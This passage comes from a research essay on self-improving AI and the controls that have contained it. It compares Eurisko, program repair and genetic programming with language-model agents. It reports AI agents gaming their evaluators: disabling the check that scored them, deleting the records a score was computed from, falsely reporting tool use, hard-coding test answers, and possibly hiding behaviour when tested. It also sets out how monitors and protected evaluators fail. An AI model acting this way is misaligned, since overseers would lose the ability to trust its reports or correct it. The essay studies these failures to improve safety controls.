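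The tool experiments provide weaker evidence of decline. Across eight models, agents that built a tool and later reused it behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average (range 56% to 76%). When researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the most careful of six models refused to turn such a project into a tool only 7.3% of the time. Both experiments show that agents are careless with tools, which is dangerous in a system that collects them. But neither compared the agents with their earlier selves, so they do not show that self-change made the agents more careless.

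Simple remedies helped but did not fully solve the problem. Telling the memory-using agent to treat its notes as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. A similar instruction about safety raised the best model's refusal rate for malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0%. Additional safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures do not describe the agents of late 2026. But the experiments show that changes that improve an agent's work can also make it less safe, even without an attacker.

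### How often people are still in the loop

Few published systems run without human review. Chen's survey of 1,250 papers distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal evaluates the changes, but people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In the third, a closed loop, the system creates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers fall into the first two groups, mostly the second. The rarest systems are closed loops that also revise their own evaluator, and Chen thinks these pose the greatest safety risks. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is a step toward such a system, although its reference examples still limit its judges.

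Safety research is scarce by comparison. Chen assigned 60 of the papers, or about 5%, to a category that combines theory, limits and safety. The share that measures safety could be higher or lower, because papers in other categories may include safety tests and many of the 60 may not. The survey is also only a sample, which one person classified, and it can cover only what laboratories publish.

In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues doubt that present systems improve themselves in the strong sense. Many self-improvement loops stop improving after a few rounds, and models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The hyperagents weaken this argument somewhat because their improved methods worked on a new task, but they still relied on outside tests.

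### Agents that do a laboratory's research

An AI company can use agents to speed up its own work without any agent editing itself. The agents write code, run experiments and monitor the training of the next model, while their own weights and scaffold stay the same. The improvement comes when the company trains and releases that model. This process can change the weights, which the Darwin Gödel Machine held fixed, but the company's staff can review the work and decide what to release.

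Chen cites an essay in which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. Choosing which problems to work on remained a bottleneck. The figure measures Claude's share of the code and does not show how much faster the next model will arrive.

The essay describes a scale from people writing all the code to agents designing and training their own successors. At that last stage, there would be little difference between an agent that edits itself and agents that do a laboratory's research. People who wanted to stay involved would have to check the agents' research, which is already difficult. Chen finds that automated researchers produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit.

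### The case for building them

Jeff Clune, who helped develop both the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents, also co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to work on self-improving AI. He discloses this interest in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* and gives three reasons for the work. He expects the benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases, to outweigh its risks. He believes people will build self-improving AI anyway, so those who care about safety should take part. He also thinks the same methods can make AI safer, for example by automatically finding a model's weaknesses.

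The second reason doesn't account for how soon self-improving AI arrives. Even if it is inevitable, another capable company could bring it forward and leave less time for safety research. Clune could reply that careful developers need to be at the frontier to influence how it is built, but that argument depends on how they act when safety would slow them down. In his essay, Clune promises to prioritize safety but doesn't say what result would make the company stop.

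The third reason has better support, but much of that support does not depend on self-editing. One of Clune's examples, Rainbow Teaming, generates varied prompts that expose a model's weaknesses, which a tool can do without rewriting itself. The closest test of his claim is the attempt to stop the Darwin Gödel Machine from falsely reporting that it had used tools. The attempt produced one agent that actually reduced the problem and another that got a perfect score by disabling the check. Self-improvement can therefore serve safety, but only as far as the evaluator can tell a real fix from a disabled check.

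More broadly, Zhang and colleagues warn in the original paper that if the benchmarks leave out a property such as safety, repeated self-modification could make a small fault worse with each generation, while the code becomes harder for people to understand. They suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. Lenat's group had added protected code to Eurisko about four decades earlier, after H59.

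## Which controls worked, and whether they carry over to present agents

Some builders of self-programming systems chose their controls in advance, and others added them only after something went wrong. The table compares the eight older cases with today's language-model agents. "None reported" does not mean nothing went wrong.

| System | What could change | Evaluator | Fixed core | Worst documented failure | Remedy |
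|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Rules, slots, control loops, some Lisp functions | Worth scores and Lenat's morning review | Almost nothing at first | A rule took credit for others' discoveries; edits wrecked the running Lisp system | Protected code against the false credit; none reported for the damage to Lisp |
| Reflective Lisp | The interpreter running the program | None; a programmer chose each change | The underlying implementation | Extensions that called themselves without end | Separate levels |
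| Genetic programming and digital evolution | Candidate programs, sometimes their way of reproducing | A fitness function, or survival | The outer loop or virtual computer | High scores for useless behavior; populations that died out | Better fitness functions, size limits |
| Program repair | Another program's code | A test suite | The search procedure, but not always the tests | A patch deleted the correct answers; others reopened a security hole | Stronger tests, a sandbox |
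| Soar | New rules | No test before use | Decision procedure, matcher, chunking | Rules that left out a condition or slowed the system down | Filters, simpler rules, faster matching |
| Schmidhuber's learners | The policy; in the unbuilt Gödel machine, all software | Reward rate, or a proof | The undo rule; no software in the Gödel machine | None reported, though one learner could delay its own evaluation | A fixed wait between checks |
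| NARS | Beliefs, skills, derived goals | Evidence and a measure of satisfaction | Inference rules, grammar | None reported; the designer expects goals to outlive their purpose | Education, still undeveloped |
| AERA | Learned models | Record of correct predictions | Executive, drives | None reported in short tests | Gradual rating of new models |
| Language-model agents | Prompts, memory, tools, control code, sometimes weights | Benchmarks, tests, AI judges | Varies; often the weights and the tests | An agent disabled the check that scored it; others refused fewer harmful requests | Hidden checks, archives, safety instructions; partial success |

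Six controls recur in these cases. Each has helped at least once, but there is also evidence against each, and some suit language-model agents better than others.

### Keep the evaluator where the system cannot write to it

Protecting the evaluator from the system it scores is the control with the most support. Protected code stopped Eurisko's H59, and agents in Baum and Durdanovic's economy exploited every means of creating money that its rules allowed. The success-story learner had no instruction that could write to its reward, and its developers report no tampering. Both H59 and the cheating Darwin Gödel Machine agent left the scoring formula alone and corrupted the records it was computed from, so the protection has to cover everything the evaluator reads.

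The Red Queen Gödel Machine changed its judges during the search, and its best programming agent outperformed one from a search with a fixed evaluator. Chen counts at least five separate projects in 2026 that improved the evaluator along with the system. A new Red Queen judge could replace an old one only if it did better on reference examples that the agents could not change. An evaluator can therefore change safely only if its replacement depends on something the system cannot change.

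A-Evolve-Training, another system in Chen's survey, corrected its own evaluator. It ran four rounds of additional training on a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human involvement. Partway through, it detected that new versions were setting records on its development metric without improving on an external measure, so it began to treat high scores on that metric as evidence against a version. The system needed the external measure to discover the fault.

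Developers of language-model agents can also run the tests and keep records of the agents' actions on a separate machine. This separation is harder when a model grades itself. Africa and Ting note that some common training methods already generate training data from a model's criticism of its own answers. Chen describes research in which rewards tied to a model's confidence reinforced the mistakes it was most confident about.

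### What a protected evaluator can miss

Africa and Ting distinguish two problems. If an agent controls its reward signal, designers have to change the architecture so that it can't. If the reward measures the wrong thing, designers have to describe the task better. A fixed core solves only the first problem, as Karl Sims's falling creatures and Eurisko's Traveller fleets showed.

Laws and institutions have similar gaps. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* argues that a model rewarded within a system of rules learns to look for differences between what the rules technically allow and what the institution intended. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, discusses the paper.

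Chen ranks proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators, followed by tests, learned judges, and a model's confidence in its own answers. In one experiment from the survey, models from three providers criticized their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount they changed per round fell by 55%, and the changes were mostly rewording. Adding a single outside check in the third round made the amount of change rise again.

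Even a proof checker can confirm only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification is right. Chen uses the term "frame lock-in" for a loop that keeps optimizing a goal no longer worth pursuing, even though its evaluator works as intended. Unlike other failures, such as increasingly uniform output, frame lock-in leaves no signs in the quantities the loop already tracks.

### Do not rely on safeguards that the system can edit

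In Eurisko and 3-Lisp, code could change or skip the checks meant to control it. Chen reports a more general version of this argument from work on an "unfireable safety kernel". Inputs that influence an agent can reach any control inside the agent's own running program, so the controls that matter have to run outside it.

Yet safeguards that a system can edit sometimes work. Eurisko's rule against replacing AND with OR was an ordinary heuristic, and it became a permanent and useful part of the system. One descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent added to its own code a check for empty patches. Both safeguards caught accidental errors, and neither system had anything to gain by removing them. That can change when the scoring changes. The agent that deleted records did so only after the researchers started using those records to score agents.

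Many safeguards for language-model agents are sentences in a prompt or a memory file, which a self-editing agent may be able to rewrite. Freezing the model's weights doesn't solve this, because the model's behavior also depends on the text it receives, as the memory experiment by Shao and colleagues showed. A check on the agent's actions would have to run where the agent's memory cannot influence it.

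### Prefer small changes of a known type

Lenat divided rules into short pieces because the edits worked more often and because the program could check each piece against what its slot was supposed to contain. The first reason matters less now. Lenat described large programs as being in a kind of unstable equilibrium, in which a random change is likely to cause an error, but a language model can often rewrite a long function without breaking it.

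The second reason still applies. Chen describes SHARP, a trading agent that can change only a structured list of decision rules. People can read the list, compare versions and restore an old one. SHARP's designers restricted it because an agent free to rewrite its whole prompt could not tell a faulty rule from bad luck in the market. Small changes also help with formal proof. Yampolskiy points out that a safety proof covers only one version of the code, but suspects that proving a slightly changed version safe is easier than starting again.

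A small change can still do a lot of damage, as H59 and Soar's slow rules did. A label can also be wrong. Language-model agents often store a skill as a written description with code attached, and researchers have built attacks in which the code does not match the description. Eurisko checked its labels by timing the code. An agent's skills need a similar check of what they do when run.

### Keep rollback, and know what it cannot reverse

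Undoing changes sped up the success-story learner, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive preserved working agents when their offspring broke. But rollback depends on an evaluator to trigger it, so it won't undo a bad change that the evaluator misses.

Restoring an agent's code also does not undo its effects outside the system, such as an email it sent or a payment it made. Chen notes that people can reverse a bad update to a model's weights, but that a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads. If 200 agents copied such a skill and each built three new skills from it, deleting the original would leave 200 copies and 600 new skills. Chen also cites a warning, from an analysis of attacks on self-changing agents, that an attacker's influence could persist and pass between agents after the attacker has lost access.

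To reverse a change, an operator needs to know where everything came from. Eurisko's units recorded who or what had created them and when, and the function that stored a value could also record the justification for it. A shared skill library could keep the same information and a list of each skill's copies, as long as the agents couldn't edit these records.

### Limit and prune what accumulates

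Useless code slowed genetic programming, and a few rules that took a lot of computation slowed Soar. NARS avoided the problem by giving each memory store a fixed size. Eurisko had a simpler safeguard. It checked whether each new concept was equivalent to one it already had, because many were.

Soar also provides evidence against pruning, since a better matching algorithm let several systems keep all their rules with little extra computation. Pruning can even do harm, as when AERA deletes an accurate model of a rare emergency. The Darwin Gödel Machine did much better when it kept weaker agents in its archive. It seems best to limit what is active and keep the rest in storage.

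Developers have good reason to limit the skills that language-model agents use. Chen describes a test called SkillsBench, in which skills written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain. A large library of model-written skills would add risk without much benefit. But pruning by usefulness would not have removed the harmful memories in Shao and colleagues' experiment, which came from ordinary repairs. Developers would also have to test how a memory affects safety.

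The most drastic limit on what a self-improving program retains is to reset it after every run. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong discussion, one participant suggested doing this and restricting the program to mathematical proofs. Resetting would prevent harmful memories from building up, but it would also erase whatever the program had learned.

### Have people review changes at a pace they can sustain

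Lenat could review Eurisko every morning because it ran on only a few workstations. Review was less effective in program repair, where developers who assessed GenProg's patches gave no sign of noticing that the patches were wrong.

Code is now produced much faster. Import AI reports an eightfold increase in lines of code at Anthropic. If the time available for review stayed the same, reviewers could spend only an eighth as long on each line. If 1,000 agents each made one change an hour for 12 hours, reviewing those changes at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours.

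People therefore have to choose what to review. If 1% of those changes affect the evaluator, the safeguards or shared memory, reviewing only these would take 10hours. This works only if the agents can't alter the program that sorts the changes, and if changes that look harmless are harmless. A reviewer might well have approved the workflow that made one of Shao and colleagues' agents less safe. Catching such cases would require testing the whole agent.

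Reviewers also need to examine the work itself, not just the agent's account of it. In a study that Chen describes, automated reviewers who saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's research papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. A review that included the code and data showed that these ratings were too high.

### The argument from weakness

An opponent of these lessons could argue as follows:

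1. The older systems were weak, slow and isolated.
2. Their controls worked because of those limits.
3. Present agents have fewer of those limits, and future systems will have fewer still.
4. The older record therefore gives little reason to expect the same controls to work again.

The first premise is largely true. Hall wrote in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that attempts to build a system that could improve itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century. Haase observed that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed AM. According to LessWrong, people had to give Eurisko many new concepts and starting heuristics for each new subject. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs. Applied to itself, it might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second, and soon nothing.

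Isolation was less complete, and GenProg's candidate patches sent so much email that a cloud provider complained. A system that was weak in general could also be strong at one task, as Eurisko was at Traveller.

The second premise is true of some controls, which depended on the system being weak. Lenat's reviews depended on the program being slow. Tierra's virtual computer confined programs that had no representation of it, and nobody reports that Eurisko's rules ever searched for a way around the protected code. Other controls depended less on weakness. The success-story learner could not have written to its reward, however capable it was, provided its designers had left it no way to do so, but a more capable system is more likely to find a way they overlooked.

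The argument also doesn't weaken the evidence from past failures. H59 required no understanding of what a score was, and GenProg deleted the correct answers through random edits. If blind search can find such exploits, a more capable search can find them too. A weak system's failures are therefore better evidence about strong systems than its successes are.

Recent evidence suggests that designers can't rely on a capable model to understand what they wanted and leave the exploit alone. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), describes agents that write the expected answers to automated tests directly into their code.

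### Four differences that limit transfer

The third premise, that present agents have fewer limits, is the hardest to dispute. In Eurisko and Soar, people could trace some faults to a single rule. An agent's prompts and code are just as readable, but their effects depend on its opaque weights. A reviewer can read every note in an agent's memory and still not be able to predict that the notes will make it refuse fewer requests. Reviewers therefore need to test the agent's behavior before and after a change, as well as inspect the change itself.

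Language models also generate changes differently from random search. If an exploit needs five particular edits and a random search has a 1 in 100 chance of making each one, its chance of making all five at once is 1 in 10 billion. A language model that understands the test may be able to write all five in one attempt. MIRI reports that exploits are becoming longer and more complex. It cites a finding that in 72% of episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the exploit, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving.

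That reasoning gives reviewers something to look for, which random mutation never did, but this advantage may not last. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns that an AI that knows it is being tested might hide the behavior its overseers are looking for.

Network access weakens rollback and containment in particular. Most of the older programs could damage only the machine they ran on. Agents that do useful work often need to send messages, install software or change other people's records. Developers can test a new version in a sandbox first, but the sandbox may leave out the systems where a mistake would matter.

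A fault that is rare in any one run can become common when a system runs many times. A fault that appears once in 10,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of appearing in 100 overnight runs, roughly the number in Eurisko's work on Traveller. With 10,000 agent runs a day, it would have about a 63% chance of appearing each day. More runs give developers more chances to discover the fault, but less time to respond before it spreads.

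### When people cannot learn from the failure

Some authors doubt that the success of all six controls on present agents would tell us much about far more capable systems. In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one participant contrasts a stage where "you can observe your failures and learn from them" with one where "failure kills the observer". Even if progress from one stage to the other were gradual, controls would still have to work the first time. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* adds that nobody can predict what properties a superintelligent system will have, so success with weaker systems may not carry over.

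Warnings also don't help people who can't interpret them. The page on early warnings compares AI companies to OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with sensors that monitored its hull. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company made several more deep dives before the vessel imploded in June 2023.

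The comparison fits some warnings better than others. Nobody can say with confidence what a small drop in an agent's refusal rate implies about its successors. But H59 had a clear cause and a known remedy, and the Darwin Gödel Machine still had the same gap. *The artificial life lesson* similarly argues that language-model laboratories ran into a problem that digital evolution researchers had documented for thirty years, gave it new names, and hardly mentioned the earlier work.

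The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* draws on past technological revolutions to make a broader case for continuity. It treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control without technical breakthroughs. But much of its evidence concerns how slowly societies adopt new technology, which is less useful for judging whether a protected evaluator would withstand a system trying to get around it.

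In the 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky rejected Eurisko as a model. He argued that safe self-improvement requires precise changes based on a precise theory of intelligence, whereas Eurisko combined whatever seemed to work. He wrote that following that path far enough "leads to shattered planets". Others replied that experiments with toy systems might still produce useful ideas, and that people had built working airplanes before they had a full theory of flight. The airplane example supports learning by experiment, but early airplanes often crashed, and people could learn from those crashes only because others survived to study them.
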